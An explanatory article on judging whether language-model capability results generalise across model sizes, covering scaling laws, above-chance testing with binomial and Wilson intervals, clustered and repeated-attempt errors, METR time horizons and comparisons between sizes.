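# Whether Capability Findings Hold Across Model Sizes

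## How a capability is tested at several model sizes

Developers of language models usually train the same design at several sizes, from versions that run on a laptop to versions that need a data centre. Researchers give all of them the same tests to learn what changes with size. Larger models usually do better, but occasionally a mid-sized model can do something that the next smaller and next larger models cannot, and it is not obvious how to interpret this.

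In an invented case, a laboratory trains six models, with 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, and gives each the same 100 four-choice questions. Guessing would get about 25 right. Five of the models get between 21 and 28, and the 2-billion model gets 34. Its nine extra right answers could be due to its size, but they could also be due to luck, a quirk of one training run, or the scoring. If the laboratory reports that the ability appears at 2 billion parameters, it also has to explain why the ability is missing at 4 billion.

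### Parameters, compute and recipe

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A "2B" model has 2 billion of them. Training adjusts these numbers to make the network better at predicting the text it is shown.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula of six FLOPs per parameter per training token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

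How fast compute grows with model size depends on how much data each model is trained on. DataDecide, an open collection of models in ten sizes that *Universal scaling law* (2026) analyses, gives each model 100 tokens per parameter, so doubling the size quadruples the compute. Wei, Tay and colleagues noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that many older families used the same amount of text for every size. In those families, doubling the size only doubles the compute. The invented laboratory's largest model has 32 times the parameters of its smallest, so under the 100-token rule it would need about a thousand times the compute. A chart with "size" on the horizontal axis would show only the 32-fold difference.

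The training recipe is everything else the developer controls. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, include the architecture, the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the random seed, and they group models into a family if they share central parts of a recipe. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, are stricter and want models that differ only in scale. A workable definition between these two is that a model family is a set of models built to the same recipe that differ mainly in size.

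The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, usually falls as models grow, so developers adjust it for each size. If the laboratory chose well at 2B and badly at 1B and 4B, the 34 right answers reflect its settings. To measure how easy such mistakes are, Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so a poor choice should matter less at 2B, but readers can't tell from a table of scores whether the settings were well chosen.

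### Smooth loss, bumpy scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way of grading the answers, and an evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks that researchers run on every model under study. Each benchmark has a chance level, which is the expected score from random guessing. It is 25% on four-choice questions and close to zero when the model must write a number.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits; at one half, the loss is 1 bit. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale (4 and 2 in those two cases), and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the two as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026),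 his counterpart at Anthropic, cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the number describes the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve science problems or write code.

Within a family, loss falls with size along a curve that researchers can write down. The usual form, which Lourie and colleagues also use, is

L = E + A / pᵃ + B / dᵇ

where p is the number of parameters, d the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that one fits to the models at hand. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms shrink steadily as parameters and data grow, so the formula has no room for a bump at 2B. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

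Scores on single tasks are less predictable than loss. Loss is averaged over a very large number of tokens and reflects every small shift in probability. A task may have only a hundred four-choice questions, each marked right or wrong, and a tiny shift between two nearly tied options can flip an answer. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tracked individual questions through the training of a 13B model and found that many alternated between right and wrong over long stretches. Task scores fluctuated similarly at other sizes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably from one saved copy of a model to the next, particularly in small models, and that averages over several tasks are easier to predict. On some tasks, scores stay at chance until a model is large and then jump, a pattern for which Wei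 and colleagues popularised the name "emergent abilities". *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

A mid-sized model sometimes beats both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. *Drivel-ology* (2025) tests whether models can interpret nonsense with a hidden point. On its detection task, with prompts in Mandarin, the 8B model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family clearly beat both the 4B and the 14B. *SRRM* (2026), a memory benchmark, reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B beat the 0.5B and the 3B on three different measures, and takes this as a sign that no single metric produced the result. That inference is reasonable, but all three measures come from the same three trained models, so an accident in training one of them could affect all three measures.

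Such reversals seem rarer when the models differ more in size. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text, and found many subtasks on which scores rise and fall several times within a family. The smaller model scored higher by enough to count in 326 of 9,768 comparisons (3.3%) where the larger one had at least twice the parameters. It did so in only 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%) between the smallest and largest models of each family.

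### Four meanings of "it holds across scale"

If the laboratory writes that its finding "holds across scale", it could mean one of four things. The first is replication at a neighbouring size, where the 1B or the 4B model also beats chance. The second is a trend with size, where scores move in a consistent direction as the models grow. The third is transfer to another family, where models built to another recipe show the same relation between size and score. The fourth is extrapolation, where the scores of smaller models predict the score of a larger one.

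People often confuse these with one another, and they shouldn't. Here are the invented family's original results and two alternatives. In this example, 33 right answers count as above chance.

| Right answers out of 100 | 0.5B | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone peak (as first told) | 27 | 22 | 34 | 26 | 21 | 28 |
| Pair | 27 | 22 | 34 | 35 | 21 | 28 |
| Slow climb | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 34 |

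In the pair, the result at 2B replicates at 4B, and there is still no trend. In the slow climb there is a trend, but only the 16B model clears the bar, so its success does not replicate at 8B. (This can only happen at the end of the range. If scores rise all the way and a model in the middle clears the bar, the next larger one must clear it too.)

A second laboratory could then train models at the same six sizes, using different data and a different architecture. If it also finds a lone peak at 2B, the pattern has transferred even though it was not replicated at a neighbouring size and there is no trend, and the test questions would need close checking. If all six of its models instead score around 25, the slow climb still describes the first family but has not transferred to the second.

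Extrapolation can also fail or succeed independently. A straight line through the slow climb, with one step for each doubling in size, predicts about 36 right answers for a 32B model. If the laboratory trains that model and it gets 27, the forecast was wrong even though the trend among the six models was real. If the second family climbs and stalls in the same way, transfer holds and extrapolation fails in both families. With the lone peak, a forecaster who averages the six scores and predicts 26 for the 32B model may be right, even without a trend or replication.

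*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how strongly small models, working as agents, tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Within a family, the larger model had the milder problem in both environments tested. Across families, the relationship with size was looser, and two models of similar size could differ widely. A line fitted to all six models predicted that the problem would vanish at 37.6B parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moved that estimate anywhere from 20B to 79B. The paper bases its claim about scale on the comparison within families and treats the pooled line as descriptive. This is the right choice because the trend has evidence from two environments, while the estimate depends on which six models the researchers were able to run.

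A finding can also transfer only partly from one model family to another. Wei and colleagues show that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA both score near zero at small sizes and well above zero at large ones on a set of arithmetic problems, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction. The jump came at 13B parameters for GPT-3 and at 68B for LaMDA.

### Who relies on these claims

Academic researchers often cannot afford to train a large model even once, so they experiment on small ones and hope the results hold for larger ones. König and colleagues call these small models proxy models, and point out that experiments on proxies alone cannot establish that the results hold. Someone has to train a larger model and check. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) made such a check, using a small Qwen2.5 model to predict which passages larger models in the same family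 would memorise. The predictions worked well on code and web text, but got worse as the gap in size widened.

Developers most commonly test at several model sizes to choose training data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes how they train small models on different mixtures of data sources, find the best weighting, and then train a large model on that mixture. The small models don't have to predict the large model's score accurately, as long as the mixture that works better at small size also works better at large size. Even this ranking can fail to hold. König and colleagues cite work in which conclusions about a dataset reversed when other training settings changed.

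Safety teams that want warning before a dangerous capability arrives need the hardest of the four claims, an extrapolation to a model that does not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and decide when to test for them. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. Van Adrichem and colleagues give early warning as one reason to want better forecasts, but they note that small models all score near zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

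### Size, compute or recipe?

Even a clean trend across model sizes doesn't show what caused it. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion, yet training them took similar amounts of compute. Both score well above chance on MMLU, a four-choice test covering 57 subjects, while models from the same two families with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing. The threshold for beating chance therefore differs by a factor of four between the two families when measured in parameters, but is nearly the same when measured in compute.

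Training data can distort a comparison across model sizes. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that when models were trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, general question answering still improved with scale, but scores on code and mathematics fell back towards chance. A chance-level score from such a model is weak evidence about the effect of its size.

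Training after pretraining can also affect capability scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, and scored 137. Kaplan credits large-scale reinforcement learning with big gains that barely changed the loss.

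Open research families let an outsider separate some of these causes. Pythia, which *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses to test forecasts, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Delphi has models at twelve levels of compute, most of them trained three times with different seeds. Product families with downloadable weights offer fewer sizes. Van Adrichem and colleagues could use six each from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and five each from Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3. König and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the parameter counts secret. A tester who sees the middle model of three beat the largest may not know whether the largest has twice as many parameters or twenty times as many.

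Successive releases are not a family, so older and newer models are a poor way to fill out such a short row of sizes. OpenAI has published losses for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training. König and colleagues add that newer models reach a given benchmark score with much less compute, and that part of the reason may be that developers increasingly choose training data to resemble the benchmarks.

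Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* offers a way to separate the effect of compute from that of the training recipe. It involves plotting capability against compute for one recipe, then finding how much less compute a better recipe needs to reach the same capability. Kaplan writes that such algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. If a mid-sized model released this year passes a test that last year's failed, a better recipe is the first explanation to check.

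## What it takes to say that one model scores above chance

Before trying to explain why a mid-sized model passes a test that the next smaller and larger models fail, researchers need good evidence that it is doing better than guessing. Suppose the invented laboratory gives its 2B model a new test of 20 four-choice questions, and the model gets 9 right. It scores 45%, while guessing would average 25%, or 5 right answers.

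The usual way to judge this starts from a null hypothesis, which is the dull explanation that the researcher hopes to rule out. Here, it is that the model picks every answer at random, with a one in four chance of being right each time, whatever happened on the other questions. The number of right answers, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(20, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 answers are right. A guesser gets exactly 9 right with probability 0.027, exactly 10 with probability 0.010, and 11 or more with probability 0.004. These add up to 0.041, so about one guesser in 24 does at least as well as this model. The calculation is one-sided because only high scores would be evidence of ability.

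By common convention, a score is above chance if a guesser would do at least as well less than 5% of the time. Nine of 20 meets that threshold, but 8 does not, since a guesser gets 8 or more about 10% of the time. On the 100-question test described earlier, the lowest score that meets it is 33, and the probability that a guesser would match or beat the 2B model's 34 is 0.028. These figures apply to one model that the laboratory picked out before seeing any scores. If it tests six sizes and reports the best, there are six chances for a model to score 9 by luck.

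The figure 0.041 is the probability that a guessing model would get at least 9 of 20 right. People often misread it as the probability that the model is guessing. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption about how likely the score would be if the model were not guessing. Suppose that a model with the ability could have any accuracy between 25% and 100%, all equally likely. It would get exactly 9 of 20 with probability 0.062, only 2.3 times the 0.027 for a guessing model. Someone who thought beforehand that guessing and ability were equally likely should now put the probability of ability at about 70%, well below the 96% that the misreading implies.

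A test this short also misses real abilities. Its power, the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, is 59% for a model whose true accuracy is 45% and 24% for a model at 35%. If the 4B model gets 7 right, the laboratory can't conclude that the model lacks the ability.

### Four ways to draw the interval

An interval is more informative than a yes or no because it gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result. It reflects sampling error, the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions or attempts. In the formulas below, N is the number of questions, k the number of right answers, a = k/N the observed accuracy and θ the unknown true accuracy. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.

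The normal approximation is the one in most textbooks:

a ± z √( a(1 − a) / N )

The square root in the formula is the standard error, which measures how far the observed accuracy typically differs from the true one. For 9 of 20 it is 11.1 percentage points. The formula fails when the model gets 0 or 20 right. In either case a(1 − a) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if 20 questions were enough to prove that the model will never succeed or never fail.

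The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of θ instead of from the observed accuracy. It keeps every θ for which the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[ a + z²/(2N) ± z √( a(1 − a)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

When a is zero, the z² terms remain, so the interval keeps some width.

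The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the θ at which a score of k or higher has a probability of 0.025, and its upper end is the θ at which a score of k or lower has a probability of 0.025.

The fourth method is Bayesian: it starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the data. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k + 1, here Beta(10, 12). The interval runs from this distribution's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th.

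| 95% interval | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 23% to 67% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16% | 26% to 66% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 17% | 23% to 68% | 83% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 0.1% to 16% | 26% to 66% | 84% to 99.9% |

For 9 of 20, the methods nearly agree, but the Wilson and Beta intervals just exclude 25%, while the other two include it. The Clopper-Pearson interval and the exact test use the same binomial probabilities but reach different verdicts because the interval allows 2.5% on each side. It excludes chance only if the one-sided probability is below 0.025, and here that probability is 0.041. Either standard is defensible if the laboratory chose it before looking at the score. If the verdict depends on that choice, the result is borderline and the sensible next step is to write more questions.

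### How often the intervals are right

A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. The share of intervals that do is called their coverage, and it is easy to measure in a simulation because the true accuracy is known. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They then measured the coverage of each kind of interval, and repeated the simulation with five random seeds.

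At 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. For shorter tests in the same set-up, I calculate coverage of about 87% at 30 questions, 77% at 10 and 50% at 3. The set-up treats every accuracy as equally likely, so the four possible scores on a three-question test are equally likely too. Two of them, 0 and 3, give an interval of zero width, which always misses.

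The bootstrap, another popular method, also fell short. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed answers and measures how much the average varies. If all 20 answers are wrong, every new sample is all wrong too, so the interval again has no width. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their targets at all four lengths. Clopper-Pearson never fell below its target, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

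The simulation's design favours the Beta interval, which assumes that all accuracies are equally likely, because in the simulation they are. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies clustered in the middle, near the top or near the bottom of the range. The Beta intervals were too wide in these cases, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the tests got longer. For a 20-question test, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

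They advise using Wilson or Beta intervals for the accuracy of a single model. The paper's full title warns against relying on the central limit theorem, the result behind the normal approximation, with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", though they don't name an exact cutoff. The problem also occurs outside simulations. On a 20-question test in which models had to spell out words by calling a separate tool for each letter, some of the normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. The better methods take a line or two of code, so there is little reason to keep using the normal approximation for small tests.

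### When nothing succeeds

Models often have no successes on tests where guessing rarely works, such as writing a program or answering with a number. On these tests, a single genuine success shows that the model can sometimes do the task. If there are no successes, the important question is how high the true success rate could still be.

A model with success rate θ fails N independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

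θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 0 of 20 that is 13.9%. A model that succeeds on one question in eight would fit the result. (The Clopper-Pearson figure of 17% in the table is higher because it allows only 2.5% on that side.)

The bound is about 3/N, a shortcut called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small θ, the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ. With 20 questions this gives 15%, which is close enough to the exact bound. Strong negative claims need many more trials, since ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

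Real evaluations often have far fewer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a task-by-task comparison of two Anthropic models in March. On one machine-learning task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt, and its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded every time. METR typically makes eight attempts per task. Eight straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, so the older model may have a fair amount of ability despite scoring 0%. The difference between eight failures and eight successes is still convincing on that task.

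A model that guesses on 20 four-choice questions will get all of them wrong only 0.3% of the time. A score far below chance usually means that something is wrong with the answer key, the grading or the assumption that chance is 25%.

### When chance is not 25%

The binomial test takes the chance level as given. If a model without the tested ability would score 34%, then a score of 45% is much less impressive, and using a different interval won't correct for a chance level that was set too low.

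The answer key may be unbalanced. If C is the right answer to 9 of the 20 questions, a model that always answers C gets 9 right without reading anything. Even when the right answers are placed at random, some letter is right at least 9 times in about 16% of such 20-question keys. Counting the letters in the key takes a minute and gives the score a model would get by always choosing each letter. If the best of these scores is close to the model's, the result is little evidence that the model can answer the questions.

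Models also tend to favour certain answer positions, which can raise their scores when the correct answers are unevenly distributed too. Suppose that A is right twice, B four times, C eight times and D six times, and that a model ignores the questions and picks C 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. It will average 8 × 0.7 + 12 × 0.1 = 6.8 right answers, or 34%. It will get 9 or more right about 15% of the time, compared with 4.1% for uniform guessing. If only the 2B model favours C, it could outscore the models closest to it in size for a reason unrelated to the subject of the test, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of size.

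One remedy is to ask each question four times and rotate the options, so that the right answer appears once in each position. A model that answers purely by letter preference then averages exactly 25%. The laboratory now has 80 answers, but they still come from only 20 questions.

Implausible wrong options also raise the chance level. If one of the four options in every question is plainly absurd, a model guessing among the other three will average 33%, and its probability of getting 9 or more of 20 questions right is 0.19. Rotating the order of the options doesn't fix this. The laboratory can check for it by testing the model on the options without the questions.

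Unreadable answers are harder to deal with. Say the laboratory actually asked 30 questions but dropped 10 replies because it could not find a letter in them, leaving 9 correct out of 20. If it had counted those 10 as wrong, the score would have been 9 out of 30, which a guesser would reach about a third of the time. But counting them as wrong is harsh, because someone who guesses on only two-thirds of the questions averages 17%, so 25% is no longer a fair comparison. A reasonable middle course is to give each unreadable reply a quarter of a point, the average for a guess, which brings the model's score to 11.5 out of 30, or 38%.

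Dropping replies distorts a score when the failures are related to the questions, as they often are. A model may run out of space while working through the hard questions and finish only the easy ones, in which case 45% is its score on easy questions. Small models also tend to be worse at following the answer format, so models of different sizes in a family can end up being scored on different sets of questions. Reports should therefore give the number of dropped replies next to every score.

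### Questions that come in groups

The calculations so far treat the 20 questions as independent, but many tests include related questions. A reading test may include several questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may repeat the same question in ten languages. If a model understands a passage, it will probably get most of the questions about it right, so each extra question adds less information than an unrelated one would.

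Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a standard correction from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a)

Here xᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. When answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When the answers are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

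Suppose the 20 questions come from five passages with four questions each, and the model's 9 right answers are split across the passages as 4, 4, 1, 0 and 0. The added sum is then 11.85. Dividing it by 400 and adding the ordinary squared standard error of 0.0124 gives 0.042, for a standard error of 20.5 percentage points instead of 11.1. The 20 questions give about as much information as six independent ones. A normal interval would run from 5% to 85%, which rules out very little.

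The correction can be just as large on established benchmarks. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 against an ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, with only three or four questions per passage, the difference was about 10%. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the standard error, so the threefold increase on DROP means the test provides about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

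If a model guessed at random on each question, its guesses would be independent, so grouping the questions by passage would not change the exact probability of 0.041. But models that lack an ability don't usually answer at random. One might pick whichever option repeats a word from the passage, which could work for all four questions on some passages and none on others. Rejecting random guessing does not rule out this explanation.

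With only five passages, the clustered formula is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that clustered normal intervals still contained the true value too rarely on small tests. Only one method reached its target coverage at every test length, a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy and estimates how much the groups differ. Finding 15 more passages would help the laboratory even more.

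### Ten attempts are not ten questions

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Suppose the laboratory asks each of its 20 questions ten times and gets 90 right answers out of 200. Treating the attempts as 200 independent questions gives a normal interval of 38% to 52%, which seems to rule out chance. But if the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the extra 180 attempts add no information, and the result is still 9 questions right and 11 wrong.

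Miller splits the uncertainty into two parts. One comes from which questions happened to be on the test, and the other from the model's inconsistency on each question. With K attempts per question, the squared standard error is

( V + W/K ) / N

where V is the variation in the model's success rate from question to question and W is its average variation within a question. More attempts shrink only W/K. In his worked example, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second attempt at every question then cuts the total variance by a third, and six attempts cut it by five-ninths. The limit is two-thirds, however many attempts one makes. In other words, unlimited attempts at 20 questions are worth one attempt each at 60.

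The correct procedure is to average the attempts at each question, then calculate the standard error across the 20 averages. If the model can answer directly, without reasoning first, researchers can also read off the probability it gives to the right option, which is equivalent to averaging infinitely many attempts. Miller warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, just to make answers consistent. Doing so makes a model that is right 60% of the time on a question always right on it, and a model that is right 40% of the time always wrong. In one of his examples, this triples the part of the variance that more attempts cannot remove.

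METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt therefore added no information on about two-thirds of the tasks.

### Accuracy on this test or on questions like it

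Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of uncertainty depends on what the laboratory wants to claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions like these that could have been included.

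If the 2B model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 45%, but its generalized accuracy might be anywhere from 26% to 66%. Nearly every claim about a capability, including "a 2B model can do this kind of problem", is about generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the benchmark questions matter, for example when a company wants a model to fill in a fixed list of forms.

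The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, illustrates this with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. Both findings can be true of the same pair, so anyone who reports that a model is "significantly better" has to specify which accuracy they mean.

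Keller and colleagues also tested a generalized linear mixed model on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. This method jointly estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, so each model's results help to estimate how hard the questions are for the others. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. However, it requires extra assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, which researchers can only partly check against the data. One model's results on 20 questions provide little data for such a method.

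An average can hide differences in how scores vary. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST, the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions. By Miller's reasoning, repeated attempts would reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and new questions would reduce it more on the table task.

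### A frontier example with few tasks

These problems all come together in METR's time horizons, among the most widely cited measurements of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it succeeds half the time. METR gives each model a collection of software tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

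Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The collection used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. To get an interval, METR draws random families, then random tasks within them, then random attempts at each task, refits the curve and repeats. This accounts for both the grouping of tasks and the difference between a new task and a new attempt. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the specific number literally.

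The collection is ten times the size of the invented laboratory's test, but few of its tasks are long enough to challenge a model like this. In January, METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals considerably. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours. The upper end of 66 hours is therefore more than twice as long as anything the model attempted, and comes from extending the curve beyond the data. The same problem arises with a score of 20 out of 20, which gives a lower bound on the ability but no upper bound.

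A few tasks can greatly change the estimate of a model's time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Better results can also lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon dropped to 9 hours, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

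The published interval also leaves out errors in the human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human times to the calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more certain than any one model's estimate, partly because an error in the human times affects all the models that attempted the same tasks.

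The collection soon could not measure stronger models reliably. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour warning applies to the older set.

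## Comparing many sizes and tasks at once

A model that guesses passes the 20-question test about 4% of the time, which is tolerable if the laboratory runs the test once. But the laboratory has six models, and if all six guess, the probability that they all get fewer than 9 right is 0.959⁶, or 0.78. At least one of them therefore passes 22% of the time.

Suppose the laboratory now writes 20 such tests, each on a different task, and gives them all to every model. This produces 120 results, one for each combination of size and task. If the tests are far too hard for the whole family and every model guesses throughout, about five results should be passes (120 × 0.041 = 4.9), and the chance of no passes is below 1%. About three of the five should be lone peaks, where a model of one of the four middle sizes passes and the models one size smaller and one size larger both fail.

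These figures assume that the models guess independently. Models in a family learn from similar data and can pick up the same habits, such as choosing the longest option, which makes their scores rise and fall together. If all six models gave identical answers, the chance of any pass would drop back to 4%, but whenever one model passed, they all would. The laboratory would then see a finding replicate at every size purely because of luck with 20 questions. A replication at a neighbouring size is better evidence if that model answers new questions.

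### What a miss at the next size is worth

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose all six models have a true accuracy of 40% on some task, well above chance. Each model passes, by getting 9 or more right, only 40% of the time, so the laboratory will typically see two or three of the six pass. All six pass in 0.4% of cases, and exactly one passes in 18%.

If the 2B model passes and both of its neighbours fail, that is only weak evidence that the 2B model alone has the ability. Two neighbours would both fail 92% of the time if they were guessing and 35% of the time if they had 40% accuracy, so the two failures favour an isolated ability by a factor of only 2.6. Someone who initially thought a shared ability was ten times as likely, perhaps because pretraining loss changes so smoothly with size, should still favour it by nearly four to one.

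A miss is much stronger evidence on a test with more questions. On the 100-question test, where passing takes at least 33 correct answers, a model with 40% accuracy passes 94% of the time, and six such models all pass about two-thirds of the time.

### Testing the difference between two sizes

Suppose the 2B model answers 9 of 20 questions correctly and the 4B model answers 7. Only the 2B score is significantly above chance, but this doesn't show that the models differ, because the scores are two questions apart and the threshold for significance happens to lie between them. Claiming that the 2B model is better requires testing the difference between the two scores.

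Both models answered the same questions, so the laboratory can compare them question by question:

| | 4B right | 4B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2B right | 5 | 4 |
| 2B wrong | 2 | 9 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right. Here, only the 2B model is right on 4 questions (b), and only the 4B model is right on 2 (c). If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, expresses this as b following a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability one half. Six coin tosses split 4 to 2 or more unevenly 69% of the time, so there is no evidence of a difference.

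For larger counts, researchers often use an approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it to 19 models:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

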